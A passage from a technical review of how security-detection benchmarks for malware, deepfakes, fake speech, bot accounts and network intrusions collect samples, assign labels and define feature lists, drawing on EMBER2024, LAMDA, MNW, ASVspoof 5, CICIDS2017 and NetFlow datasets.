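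The measured miss rate is still more precise for some file types than others. If a detector misses 5% of malware, chance can shift the rate measured on a week's 250 malicious Linux files by about 2.7 percentage points either way, compared with 0.4 points for 15,000 malicious Windows files. Weekly Linux results can therefore show only large changes.

However, the quotas hide real surges. A detector that misses 5% of Windows malware and 20% of Android malware would miss 6.2% overall under EMBER2024's quotas for those two platforms. If Android malware grew until it was as common as Windows malware, the detector would miss 12.5% of the attacks in circulation, but its miss rate on the benchmark would still be 6.2%. A surge by a single family does show up, as a larger share of its group, unless the new files are so alike that the TLSH rule removes most of them.

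Maintainers can keep the quotas and still record surges by publishing the number of eligible files in each group before the draw. If group g had N_g malicious files and the detector's false negative rate on the sample from it is FNR_g, then the rate for the whole feed is

FNR = Σ N_g · FNR_g / Σ N_g

Users could then report one score that weights each week equally, for studying drift, and another weighted by the samples that arrived. The second score would describe uploads to VirusTotal, which are not the same as attacks on users.

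### Files that antivirus products missed

EMBER2024's challenge set contains 6,315 files that none of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues labeled them malicious because enough products flagged them in a scan at least 30 days later. Such files are rare, so the researchers took them from all 64 weeks. They also made sure that the training and test sets contained no near-duplicates from the same week.

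The baseline detector's PR AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.572, partly because attacks made up a small share of this test. Class balance also distorts comparisons within the challenge set. Joyce and colleagues trained a separate detector for each file type and tested it on the challenge files of that type, mixed with the benign files from the main test.

| File type | Share of attacks in the test | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
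|---|---|---|---|
| .NET | 3% | 0.987 | 0.854 |
| Windows, 32-bit | 2% | 0.969 | 0.665 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 1% | 0.950 | 0.465 |
| Linux | 11% | 0.931 | 0.601 |
| Android | 1% | 0.910 | 0.237 |
| PDF | 12% | 0.907 | 0.784 |

The PDF detector is second best by PR AUC but worst by ROC AUC, which does not depend on the base rate. The Android test set has only 256 malicious apps among some 24,000 benign ones, so a few hundred benign apps with very high scores would also be enough to lower its PR AUC that far. The detector trained on all file types had a PR AUC of 0.764 on the same apps, despite a lower ROC AUC of 0.870. Joyce and colleagues call Android and 64-bit Windows files particularly difficult to detect, but the class balance accounts for some of that. Using the same ratio of attacks to benign files for every type would make the results easier to compare.

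The challenge set provides little evidence of how well detectors handle files newer than their training data. Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of its 4,868 Windows files first appeared after the training period ended. A low score on the rest reflects evasion, or perhaps unusual kinds of file, but not the detector's age.

By definition, every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed these files at first, so a new detector that catches half of them is not necessarily better than those products and may just make different mistakes. A detector that works like the antivirus products will probably look worse on this set than it is. The set also leaves out files that the products never learned to catch.

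A larger challenge set seems feasible. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that 0.3% of new files had no detections at first but were later flagged by several products. At a million new files a day, that would be about 3,000. EMBER2024's stricter labelling rule would admit fewer, but maintainers with access to the full feed could probably collect thousands for each release and restrict them to the test period.

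### A few samples from many generators

Deepfakes have no equivalent of VirusTotal, and new tools for generating them matter more than new variants. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, therefore chose to cover many generators with relatively few samples from each. MNW stands for Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, a human rights organisation. The first version, from July 2025, has 250 images from each of 43 image generators, ten videos from each of 27 video tools and 250 voice clips from each of 40 speech generators. It also includes three altered versions of every voice clip, for example with background noise, which brings the audio collection to 40,000 clips.

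Roca and colleagues argue that a good test needs a relatively small number of samples from as many generators as possible. Statistics support them. Images from one generator share the same traces, so a detector tends to catch most of them or miss most of them. If the detection rate varies between generators with standard deviation s, and the test has n images from each of G generators, the standard error of the average detection rate p is roughly

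√(s²/G + p(1 − p)/(G·n))

Suppose p is 80% and s is 20 points. With 43 generators and 250 images each, the standard error is 3.1 points. Ten times as many images per generator would barely reduce it. Spreading the same 10,750 images over only eight generators, the number of diffusion models in an earlier dataset that the paper criticises, would raise it to 7.1 points. This calculation treats the chosen generators as a random sample of those in use, which they are not, but the advantage of using more generators is clear.

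Small samples are easier to collect at every update. Some generators work only through a website, where someone has to make each image by hand, and 250 images is a realistic number. A small dataset is also less tempting to train on, which MNW's licence forbids.

The design has drawbacks. Ten videos are too few to judge a detector on any one tool, since a detector that catches eight of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Every generator also counts equally, however many people use it. The generated part of MNW contains only fakes, so users must add their own real photographs and recordings to measure false positives. If those differ from the fakes in format or subject, a detector may learn that difference instead of how to tell real from fake.

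MNW also includes real cases that journalists and fact-checkers could not settle alone and sent to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The files have the poor quality and heavy compression of material that circulates online. The force's experts sorted the cases into likely manipulated, likely authentic and inconclusive, and the inconclusive cases have no reliable label.

The maintainers plan an update each spring and autumn, according to a summary on daily.dev, a technology news site. Microsoft's page for the benchmark gives spring 2026 as the latest update. It also lists generators' release dates, which would let users test a detector only on generators released after it. A copy of the *MNW Benchmark Dataset* on Hugging Face has 15,250 image entries, exactly 61 sets of 250, so the collection has probably grown by well over a dozen generators since its launch.

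### Attacks made for the test

Neither a feed nor a set of generators' default outputs shows how attackers would respond to a particular detector. ASVspoof, a series of public contests in detecting fake speech, partly solves this problem. For its fifth edition, the organisers recruited outside researchers to create the attacks and let them practise against detectors (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*).

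The organisers divided recordings of real speakers into three parts. One group of contributors used the first part to build systems that generate fake speech, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second group built its own systems from the second part, tested the fake voices on the stand-in detectors, and adjusted the systems to fool those detectors more often. It then used the adjusted systems to imitate speakers in the third part. Some of these fakes also went through filters designed to mislead detectors. The final test had 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training or development data.

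The two baseline detectors had done well on earlier editions but did poorly on these attacks. Their equal error rates (the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal) were 29% and 36%. The best entry that used only the contest's own training data reached 8.6%, and the best with outside data reached 2.6%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that more advanced attacks and recordings made outside a studio may explain the baselines' poor results. The baselines probably also did poorly because the contributors had in effect practised against detectors much like them. The stand-ins included the same two designs as the baselines, trained on speakers and attacks from the same sources. The files in EMBER2024's challenge set had similarly already got past antivirus products. The other entries did not face attacks tuned to them so directly, so their lead over the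 baselines overstates how much better they would do against an attacker who could practise on them too.

At least seven of the 16 attacks were also not entirely new, because they modify or extend systems from the development set, which contestants had. Still, the method produces attacks that respond to detectors without waiting for real attackers to adapt. The organisers of a living benchmark could use the best detectors from one release as the stand-ins for the next. But recruiting contributors takes time. The contest used to run every two years, but three years passed between the fourth and fifth editions, and *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) still calls ASVspoof 5 the latest release.

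### What people notice and report

Feeds contain mostly what someone has already noticed. This bias is visible in VirusTotal's feed, which van Liebergen and colleagues compared with records from tens of millions of computers running one company's antivirus software. Over the same month, 37% of the files in the feed had at least four detections, while the antivirus software raised alerts on only 0.3% of the files on customers' computers. The difference between the two criteria is far too small to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. People upload files that worry them and may deliberately leave out files they know to be safe.

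The mix of malware families also differed significantly between the feed and the computers. A family that is common on VirusTotal may affect few people, and the researchers warn against using the feed to judge a family's impact. The same bias affects benign files. Somebody chose to upload each benign file in EMBER2024, so the false positive rate may differ on the software most people run.

The public family labels for VirusShare's malware cover only files up to April 2019, about four fifths of the collection. AndroZoo, the source of LAMDA's apps, suits a benchmark better because it also has benign files. For Deepfake-Eval-2024, Chandra and colleagues collected only items that users had flagged, so the dataset leaves out fakes convincing enough that nobody questioned them.

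Collectors can find some of what people miss by grouping similar files. Van Liebergen and colleagues grouped the 235 million files in their study by shared features, such as internal structure, in 15 hours. They found 190,000 files with no detections in groups where most files had been detected. Many of these are probably malware that every product missed, and a maintainer could have analysts check a sample for the challenge set. This method works only for relatives of known malware. For entirely new attacks, there is no good substitute for checking a random sample of ordinary traffic, which would require help from the companies that hold it.

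### How collection can give away the answer

Bias in collection can also make a test far too easy. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 11 datasets for detecting Twitter bots (automated accounts). Published detectors built on large neural networks or hundreds of features had near-perfect scores on many of these datasets. The researchers instead trained shallow decision trees, which classify an account using at most four yes/no questions in a row.

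The simple trees nearly matched the best tools. On the ten datasets with a published accuracy for comparison, the trees came within five percentage points of it on seven and within ten on nine. On some datasets they did worse by F1, a stricter measure when one class is rare.

In one widely used dataset, a single question separated people from bots with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. In another dataset, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best tool, because the dataset's makers had started from well-known accounts and labelled every verified account as human. In a third, the account's creation date accounted for much of the accuracy, probably because the researchers had collected spam accounts soon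 after their creation.

Some detection problems may really be simple, so a simple rule that works doesn't prove that a dataset is bad. To test whether bot detection is one of these problems, Hays and colleagues trained larger models on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. On six of ten datasets, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on bots and on humans) was between 52% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. It was 77% or more on three, which shared accounts or collection methods with others. The models should have done well on all ten if bots were easy to recognise in general.

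The datasets contain different kinds of bot, such as spammers and fake followers, which must explain some of the failures, since a detector trained on one kind would naturally miss another. But Hays and colleagues also found that simple rules could tell which dataset an account came from even among bots of the same kind. Real differences between groups of spammers may contribute to this, but the earthquake and verification examples leave little doubt that collection methods were a major cause.

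EMBER2024 avoids the most obvious version of this problem by taking malicious and benign files from the same service, in the same weeks and in equal numbers for each file type. Subtler clues may remain, so it makes sense to repeat both of Hays and colleagues' tests before every release. If a small decision tree performs nearly as well as the best detector, the maintainers should check which features it uses. Features that describe what an attack does are fine, but if the tree relies on where or when a sample was collected, the maintainers should fix the collection process and draw new samples.

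## Labelling samples whose status is still changing

Once maintainers have collected a week's samples, they must decide which ones are attacks. Nobody can examine EMBER2024's 50,500 files a week by hand, so malware benchmarks rely on antivirus engines, the scanning software that vendors supply to VirusTotal. Engines often disagree, and their verdicts on a new file can change for months. Maintainers therefore need a rule for how many engines must agree and how long to wait.

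### Why verdicts change

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) followed 14,423 Windows programs that first reached VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half had at least one detection that day. The researchers rescanned every file daily for 13 months and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. They counted 2.57 million verdict changes. More than two thirds of these were glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and then reversed it at the next scan.

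In 67% of cases, the vendor had updated the engine between the two scans. In another 15%, the engine's version and update date were the same both times, and the researchers could not explain the different result. About 3% probably arose because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine and does not update them all at once.

The set of engines also changes. Nine joined VirusTotal during the study and four left. Engines can also drop out of the report on a single file. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (Salem, 2020) describes a case from a set of 100 Android apps from 2019 that Salem had checked by hand. One of the ten malicious apps in the set had six detections on 27 September 2019 and only one six weeks later. Four of the engines that had flagged it were missing from the second report, and a fifth had changed its verdict. Two of the missing engines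 had meanwhile appeared in reports on other apps, and Salem found no explanation.

Detections are also not always independent. Some vendors license another company's engine, and others share an owner. Zhu and colleagues found six engines that gave nearly identical verdicts, day by day, on 98% of the files. Five detections from that group may be little more evidence than one.

### Two rules applied to one app

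The simplest rule is to call a file malware if any VirusTotal engine flags it. Of 93 papers that explained how they used VirusTotal, 50 used this rule. It is a poor rule because 41.6% of the files in the 13-month study would have changed label at least once. Requiring two detections reduced that to 3.1%, and every threshold from 2 to 31 kept it below 10%. Changes in different engines' verdicts largely cancel out, so the number of detections can stay above or below the threshold even as individual verdicts change.

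The main benchmarks use thresholds in this stable range. LAMDA counts an Android app as malware if at least four engines flag it and as benign if none do. The rule comes from earlier work, including TESSERACT, a dataset of apps from 2014 to 2016. To label a file as malware, EMBER2024 requires detections from five engines with no known relationship to one another, such as a licence, a merger or a public agreement to share data. A benign file must have no detections in a scan at least 30 days after it first reached VirusTotal. Both benchmarks discard samples that have some detections but too few to count as malware.

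The table shows a hypothetical malicious app that no engine flags at first. By day 30, four engines flag it, but three of them use the same underlying technology and so count as one.

| | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines that flag the app | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Unrelated engines among them | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Label under the LAMDA and TESSERACT rule | benign | malware | malware |
| Label under the EMBER2024 rule | none yet | uncertain | malware |

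Without a waiting period, the first rule mislabels the app on day 0. EMBER2024's rule never mislabels it but takes longer to assign a label. The app would also qualify for EMBER2024's challenge set because it had no detections at first.

Joyce and colleagues looked files up a second time after at least 90 days, but this lookup did not rescan them. They ensured a later scan only for files they suspected were benign. If an app started with two detections and nobody resubmitted it, its report on day 90 could still have shown two, and it would have dropped out of the dataset. A living benchmark should rescan all its candidates on the same schedule, including the doubtful ones.

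Excluding related engines is a clear improvement, but maintainers need to know which engines are related. Zhu and colleagues also found close agreement between engines from Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren, which were separate companies. Maintainers could measure such agreement on their own files before each release and treat engines that nearly always match as one. Before they adopt a rule, they can test it on the researchers' published dataset of daily verdicts, described in *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

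### The discarded middle

Leaving out doubtful files makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Both rules remove harmless programs that one or two engines flag, the kind a new detector might also flag. They also remove malware that only a few engines recognise. EMBER2024's challenge set restores some of the hard malware, but there is no matching set of hard benign files. The false positive rates measured on both benchmarks are therefore probably too low.

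Under LAMDA's rule, the September reports on Salem's ten malicious apps would lead to eight being labelled malware, one benign, and one discarded. By November, only six would be labelled malware and three would be discarded. The sample is tiny, but the discarded apps were ones that few engines recognised.

Chance also affects the labels, because both rules separate benign from uncertain files at a single detection, the least stable threshold. In the 13-month study, 6,975 files never had two detections on the same day. Of these, 5,623 had one detection on at least one day, so whether a benchmark treated them as benign or uncertain would have depended on the scan date. Most of these detections were probably false alarms that vanished the next day. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning each file on three consecutive days to remove such glitches. Scanning a week of EMBER2024's files three times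 would take 151,500 requests, or nearly eight days at the 20,000 a day that Salem's academic licence allowed. Maintainers would need a higher daily limit, or could repeat the scan only for files with one or two detections.

Maintainers could make better use of the middle by publishing it as a separate group that doesn't count towards the main score. They could rescan this group for each new release and move files out as the engines reach agreement. Meanwhile, users could see how often a detector flags the doubtful files, though nobody yet knows which of those alarms are correct.

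### Fresh samples or settled labels

If maintainers wait 90 days after the last file arrives to get better labels, the newest file in the release is three months old. At the average rates of decay estimated earlier, a detector loses about one point of F1 on Windows malware in three months, while its false negative rate on Android malware rises by about five points, so the wait is more of a problem for Android.

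Most of the benefit of waiting to label a sample comes from malware that no engine recognises at first. Van Liebergen and colleagues put this at 0.3% of new files, all of which would be labelled benign on day 0. Further waiting helps less. Zhu and colleagues recorded verdict changes in every week of their study, and individual engines' verdicts did not become more stable as the files got older.

Some labels do change much later. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*, describe an app that an earlier dataset had listed as benign. No engine detected it in its last scan, in 2013, but when they had it rescanned in 2018, 17 engines flagged it as adware or something similar. Six months later the number had fallen to 10. Nobody had scanned the app between 2013 and 2018, so we can't tell when the engines first recognised it.

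LAMDA provides the best figures on how common such changes are. Haque and colleagues compared the detection counts behind their labels with newer VirusTotal reports for all 369,906 malicious apps. The count had risen for 53% of the apps and fallen for 16%. Another 2,985 apps (0.8%) now counted as benign, almost four fifths of them from 2017 and 2018. Of the 2017 malware, 5.2% now counted as benign, and another 24% had lost more than half of its detections.

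LAMDA's detectors also did badly in these years, so bad labels may have caused some of the apparent drift. If the detector had passed all the 2017 apps that now count as benign, correcting their labels would lower its false negative rate by at most about five points. The rate averaged 50% over 2016 and 2017, so most of the decay must have another cause. However, these figures cover only apps first labelled as malware, not apps first labelled benign that engines have since flagged.

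Haque and colleagues also tested whether weakly supported labels explain the decay. They built ten versions of the dataset, each with all the benign apps but only the malware flagged by exactly four engines, exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. With four detections, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.85 on apps from the training years to 0.24 on apps from 2016 and 2017. With thirteen, it fell from 0.84 to 0.21. Performance thus drops about as much when many engines agree on the malware as when the malware barely qualifies. Raising the threshold to five detections would also remove 12% of LAMDA's malware, and raising it to ten would remove 58%.

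For a living benchmark, the sensible compromise is to publish provisional labels after about 30 days, then issue a new release with settled, corrected labels after 90 days or more. Researchers who need the latest attacks could use the provisional version, and those comparing detectors that differ by a point or two could wait. The *Maat* example suggests also rescanning older test sets about once a year.

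### Stable labels can still be wrong

A label can stay the same for a year because most engines make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues checked for this using programs whose nature they knew, four existing ransomware programs and two harmless ones. They disguised the programs' code with tools that legitimate developers also use to protect their software from copying. About a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of the disguised harmless programs.

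That is around 16 engines, so a threshold of four or five would label most of these harmless programs as malware. False labels were rare only at thresholds between about 45 and 55, and those thresholds missed about half the ransomware. On 156 harmless programs that the researchers compiled without disguising them, any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well. The samples are few and the malware is all ransomware, but the engines seem to count the disguise itself as a sign of malware, so a benchmark should have analysts check disguised programs separately.

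Engines also miss malware for years. One of Salem's students turned an open-source email app into ransomware as a course exercise, and every engine on VirusTotal still labelled it benign about three years later. This is an extreme case, because vendors have little reason to look for a student project that never spread. A more general problem for Android apps is that some vendors appear to supply VirusTotal with engines made for Windows. BitDefender's engine on VirusTotal flagged none of the malicious apps in Salem's two hand-checked sets, while its phone app detected 56.5% of them in the older set and 20% in the newer one.

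Undetected malware among the benign files makes good detectors look worse. Suppose a share ε of the files labelled benign are really malware, and the detector catches a share c of them. Its measured false positive rate is then

measured FPR = (1 − ε) · true FPR + ε · c

If ε is 0.5% and the detector catches 90% of the hidden malware, a true false positive rate of 1% appears as 1.4%. A true rate of 0.1% appears as 0.55%, more than five times the true value. A detector that misses all the hidden malware, as the engines did, would show almost exactly its true rate. Label errors of this size hardly matter for a detector that raises many false alarms, but they can reverse the ranking of two detectors that raise few.

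Salem and colleagues propose Maat, a tool that replaces fixed thresholds with a trained model. Maat uses VirusTotal reports on apps with known labels to work out which engines are currently correct and stable, then trains the model to label other apps from their reports. It labelled 200 hand-checked apps more consistently over time than fixed thresholds did. But it needs a reliably labelled reference set that includes new malware. Malicious apps typically had 15 to 20 detections in the older hand-checked set, compared with about seven in the 2019 set, so a rule tuned only on old malware can miss new malware.

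A learned rule would also change from release to release, so some of the change in detectors' scores would come from the labelling. A fixed threshold is easier to explain and reproduce. Thresholds of three to six engines worked best on both of Salem's sets, which supports the thresholds used in LAMDA and EMBER2024. Maintainers could keep such a threshold and test it on a few hundred newly hand-checked files before each release, changing it only if it starts to fail.

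### Naming the families

Researchers use family names to test detectors on new families and to see which attacks a detector misses. Each antivirus vendor has its own names. Joyce and colleagues give an example of an invented VirusTotal report in which Microsoft's label is "TrojanDownloader:Win32/Nemucod!ml" and another vendor's is "Trojan.WIN32.cryxos.5913".

AVClass2, which produced LAMDA's family names, splits such labels into words and removes generic ones such as "trojan" and "win32". It then merges names it treats as aliases and looks for the family that the engines' labels support. Here that leaves "nemucod" and "cryxos", and the choice between them would depend on the remaining engines' labels. EMBER2024 uses ClarAVy, which combines the labels with a Bayesian method and gives each family name a confidence score. ClarAVy named a family for 84% of EMBER2024's malware. AVClass2 left more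 than 150,000 of LAMDA's malicious apps, about two in five, without a family label.

Both tools can only be as good as the vendors' labels. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that takes its family names from experts' technical reports instead. Each report had to name a family, identify the exact files by their digital fingerprints and give enough detail for the researchers to check the attribution. The dataset contains 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families, based on 276 reports.

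AVClass2 and ClarAVy agreed with each other but disagreed with the experts on 25.4% of the apps that both tools could name. Two tools that use the same vendors' labels will tend to repeat the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a name is right. Two malware family classifiers were over 96% accurate when trained on expert labels, but only about 60% accurate when trained on antivirus labels and measured against the experts' names.

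Part of that gap may come from how families are named rather than how samples are grouped. If the antivirus labels consistently call a family by another name, a classifier can group its members perfectly and still get every name wrong. Bai and colleagues found that keeping only ClarAVy's more confident labels improved the grouping but did not make the names reliable. Grouping matters more for a test on new families, but if vendors rename an old family, the benchmark may count it as new, which would make a detector seem better at handling new families than it is.

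Experts also disagree about some samples. In their reports, Kaspersky calls one app Youzicheng, while IBM calls the same file Cookiethief and describes quite different behaviour. Bai and colleagues could not tell which was right, so they discarded it and three other apps with conflicting names.

The bigger drawback of expert reports is that they are slow and cover few files. Only 29% of the apps in *AndroTruth* appeared in a public report within 90 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year. Analysts also choose what to write about, and banking trojans and spyware make up nearly 70% of the dataset. A living benchmark would have to name most of its files automatically and use expert names to check the naming tools on a small sample. It should also keep the vendors' original labels so that anyone can recompute the families when the tools improve.

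### Labels outside malware

The problem is smaller when the collectors make the attacks themselves. They know a generated image is fake the day they make it, so the generated part of the MNW deepfake benchmark needs no waiting period, and neither does the fake speech in ASVspoof 5. Material from real life is less certain, and MNW's "inconclusive" category for real-world cases is a good model for other benchmarks. Counting an inconclusive video as either real or fake would reward some detectors for guessing. Maintainers can still usefully check whether a detector gives confident answers on such cases, and they can reclassify a case if new evidence turns up.

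A maintainer can label a jailbreak prompt by what it tries to do or by whether it gets a harmful answer. The first label should stay the same, but the second can change whenever a company updates its chatbot, so labelling by intent is the better choice for a detector benchmark. Maintainers who also record whether a prompt worked should include the chatbot version and the date.

Network traffic is harder to label than files. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) explain that traffic that signals an attack on one network may be normal on another. An infected computer also keeps sending ordinary traffic, so labelling everything it sends as an attack would be wrong. Even specialists may struggle to label traffic, which rules out paying large numbers of untrained people to do it, as makers of image datasets often do. Most public datasets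 therefore come from laboratory networks where researchers launch the attacks themselves.

### Errors found after release

Knowing when attacks took place does not guarantee correct labels, as CICIDS2017 shows. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made this widely used dataset by running a small test network for five days in July 2017 and attacking it on a schedule. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) reported errors in how its makers generated the traffic, grouped packets into connections, calculated the features and assigned the labels. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records.

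One error came from the software that grouped the packets, which closed some connections too early and recorded their last few packets as separate connections. Because the labels depended on network addresses and times, these harmless leftovers could be labelled as attacks. The researchers also gave attempted attacks that never delivered anything harmful a separate label, similar to MNW's inconclusive category. Detectors trained and tested on the corrected data did markedly better, so some of their earlier mistakes had been caused by errors in the dataset.

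Lanvin and colleagues found further errors in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes* (2022), including duplicated packets, misordered packets and an unlabelled attack. Liu, Engelen and colleagues reported more errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets* (2022). Several versions of CICIDS2017 are now in circulation, so a score on it means little unless the version is specified.

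Outsiders could correct CICIDS2017 because its makers published the recorded packets as well as the features. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that some intrusion datasets contain only the features, and that few come with the code and settings used for labelling. Maintainers of a living benchmark should publish that code and keep the raw data, even if they can share the data only with approved reviewers.

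Living benchmarks also need a way for people to report errors. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, lets vendors review the samples they missed and dispute them. *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, a post accompanying the *Malware Protection Test March 2017* (2017), gives figures for that test. It used about 38,000 samples, and nine of the 21 participating vendors gave feedback. They disputed 38 samples, and the testers accepted 25 of the disputes. The testers also removed some samples before any vendor had complained.

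All 38 files did something suspicious, and none was corrupt or clearly harmless. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a file was malware or merely unwanted software. The accepted disputes concerned less than 0.1% of the samples and did not change any product's ranking. AV-Comparatives makes the final decision itself, which seems right, because vendors have an interest in the outcome and sometimes dispute files that are plainly malicious.

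This system can overlook labelling errors because vendors review only their own misses. If every product flags a harmless file that the testers have labelled as malware, no vendor has a reason to object. The same would happen on a public benchmark, where developers look most closely at the samples that lower their scores. Maintainers should therefore also have analysts check a random sample of labels that nobody has disputed. If they check 300 files and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the undisputed labels are wrong. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 files without finding an error.

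## Standardising the feature list

After labelling the samples, maintainers must convert each one into input for a detector. For malware and network traffic, this is usually a row of numbers, and the feature list defines the columns. A complete list names the columns and specifies what one row represents, which software takes each measurement and with what settings, what to enter when a measurement fails, and which columns detectors may not use.

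Software usually groups network packets into flows. A flow is the packets that pass between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol, and each flow becomes a row in the dataset. If one dataset records how long each flow lasted and another records the average gap between its packets instead, a detector trained on the first cannot run on the second. Researchers can retrain it on the second dataset's columns, but if its score then changes, they can't tell whether the attacks, the network or the columns caused the change.

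### Four datasets with three features in common

*Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) examines four widely used datasets from test networks. The makers of each dataset chose their own features, between 42 and 75 of them, and only three features appeared in all four datasets. The paper instead proposes using NetFlow, a format for traffic summaries that Cisco introduced in 1996 and most routers and switches can produce.

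Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues had first attempted a standard feature list in *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020). They went back to the four datasets' packet recordings and extracted the same 12 NetFlow fields from each, such as the protocol, the duration and the number of bytes in each direction. The 2021 paper extended the list to 43 fields, adding packet sizes, retransmissions and details of a few protocols. The researchers labelled the flows by matching each flow's addresses, ports and protocol against the original records of attacks. As they describe it, the matching did not use the time, so a harmless flow that reused an attack's addresses and ports would count as an attack.

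For each version, they trained a detector that combines many randomised decision trees on 70% of the flows and tested it on the rest. They removed addresses and ports so that it could not learn which machines launched the attacks. Each cell in the table gives the false negative rate, then the false positive rate.

| Dataset | Original features | 12 NetFlow fields | 43 NetFlow fields |
|---|---|---|---|
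| UNSW-NB15 | 8.75% / 0.35% | 9.30% / 1.01% | 2.93% / 0.16% |
| BoT-IoT | 0.00% / 1.05% | 6.30% / 1.13% | 0.00% / 0.26% |
| ToN-IoT | 2.14% / 2.10% | 0.33% / 0.37% | 0.24% / 0.58% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 5.25% / 1.07% | 5.29% / 4.59% | 3.11% / 0.31% |

The detector did worse with 12 fields than with the original features on three of the four datasets, but with 43 fields it did at least as well on all four. The 43-field result surprised the researchers because each original feature list was tailored to its dataset.

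However, the rows changed along with the columns. BoT-IoT has 3.7 million flows in its original form, 0.6 million in the 12-field version and 37.8 million in the 43-field version, although the same program, nProbe, produced both NetFlow versions from the dataset's public recordings. In ToN-IoT, attacks fell from 96% of flows in the original to 64% in the 43-field version. The detectors were not classifying the same items, so some of the improvement may come from easier rows. Different rules for when a flow ends, or using only some of the recordings, could have changed the rows. The 2020 paper gives the full nProbe command, which is good practice, but sets no time limit for a flow, so the result also depends on the program's defaults.

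The averages also hide losses on particular attacks. In a second test, the classifier had to identify the type of attack. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, moving from the original features to the 43 fields raised the share of correctly identified flows from 70% to 100% for one slow denial-of-service attack, but lowered it from 72% to 29% for a cross-site scripting attack, which targets a website's visitors, and from 100% to 57% for one kind of distributed denial-of-service attack. The classifier may have mistaken some of these flows for another attack rather than for benign traffic. The overall score still rose because web attacks make up only about one flow in 5,400.

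NetFlow fields come from packet headers, which do not contain the text of a web request. The original features also lack that text, but they include the times between packets, which the 43 NetFlow fields omit. The missing timing data may explain some of the losses, which is a good reason to report results by attack type before adopting a common list.

### NetFlow or CICFlowMeter

The original features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 came from CICFlowMeter, a free program that calculates more than 80 statistics for each flow. In *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021) also converted ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT to the CICFlowMeter format, so that they could compare it with NetFlow on three datasets. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a small neural network caught more attacks with the 43 NetFlow fields than with CICFlowMeter's features (94.7%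 against 85.7%) and raised fewer false alarms. On the other two datasets, a random forest had almost perfect scores with either feature list.

The researchers conclude that NetFlow is consistently better, but on ToN-IoT the neural network's false positive rate was higher with NetFlow (6.1%) than with CICFlowMeter (4.5%). The network also caught more attacks with NetFlow and had a slightly higher ROC AUC, so the choice of threshold may explain the extra false alarms.

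A more serious doubt is that the detectors may have learned to recognise the attacking machines rather than the attacks. One of the most influential NetFlow fields was "time to live", a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. On a test network where a few machines launch all the attacks, this counter can help identify those machines even without their addresses. In their earlier comparison, Sarhan and colleagues had removed it from UNSW-NB15 because it correlated so strongly with the labels, but they kept it for the other three datasets. Some of NetFlow's lead could come from this counter. Training on one dataset and testing on another, which a common feature list makes possible, would help show whether it does, but both comparisons trained and tested within the same dataset.

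The field has not settled on NetFlow either. In *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, Wu (2026) still calls CICFlowMeter's list the de facto standard. Goldschmidt and Chudá found lists ranging from 10–15 basic features to over 100 statistics, none of them widely accepted.

Naming the extraction tool does not standardise the feature list. According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), CICFlowMeter's users can add or drop features and change how long a flow may last, and there is a community Python version as well as the original Java one. *ConCap* (2025) notes that CICFlowMeter and Argus, another common tool, build flows differently. CICFlowMeter also produced the CICIDS2017 dataset, in which some connections ended too early.

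Similar confusion affects the NetFlow datasets. In *GreenNIDS*, Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula (2026) ran experiments on three versions, with 10, 41 and 51 inputs. The 41 inputs are probably version 2's 43 fields without the two addresses. Sarhan and colleagues also removed the two port numbers, which would leave 39. Two papers can therefore report scores on "version 2" for detectors with different inputs, so a benchmark should publish the exact list of permitted columns as well as a version number.

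The 43 fields are the better starting point for a living benchmark, because there are fewer of them and existing network equipment can supply most of the underlying data. Maintainers should add packet timing and report scores with and without the time-to-live fields.

### EMBER's three versions

Windows malware research has come closer to a common feature list because many researchers adopted EMBER's. Versions 1 and 2 came with the 2017 and 2018 datasets, and Joyce and colleagues introduced version 3 with EMBER2024.

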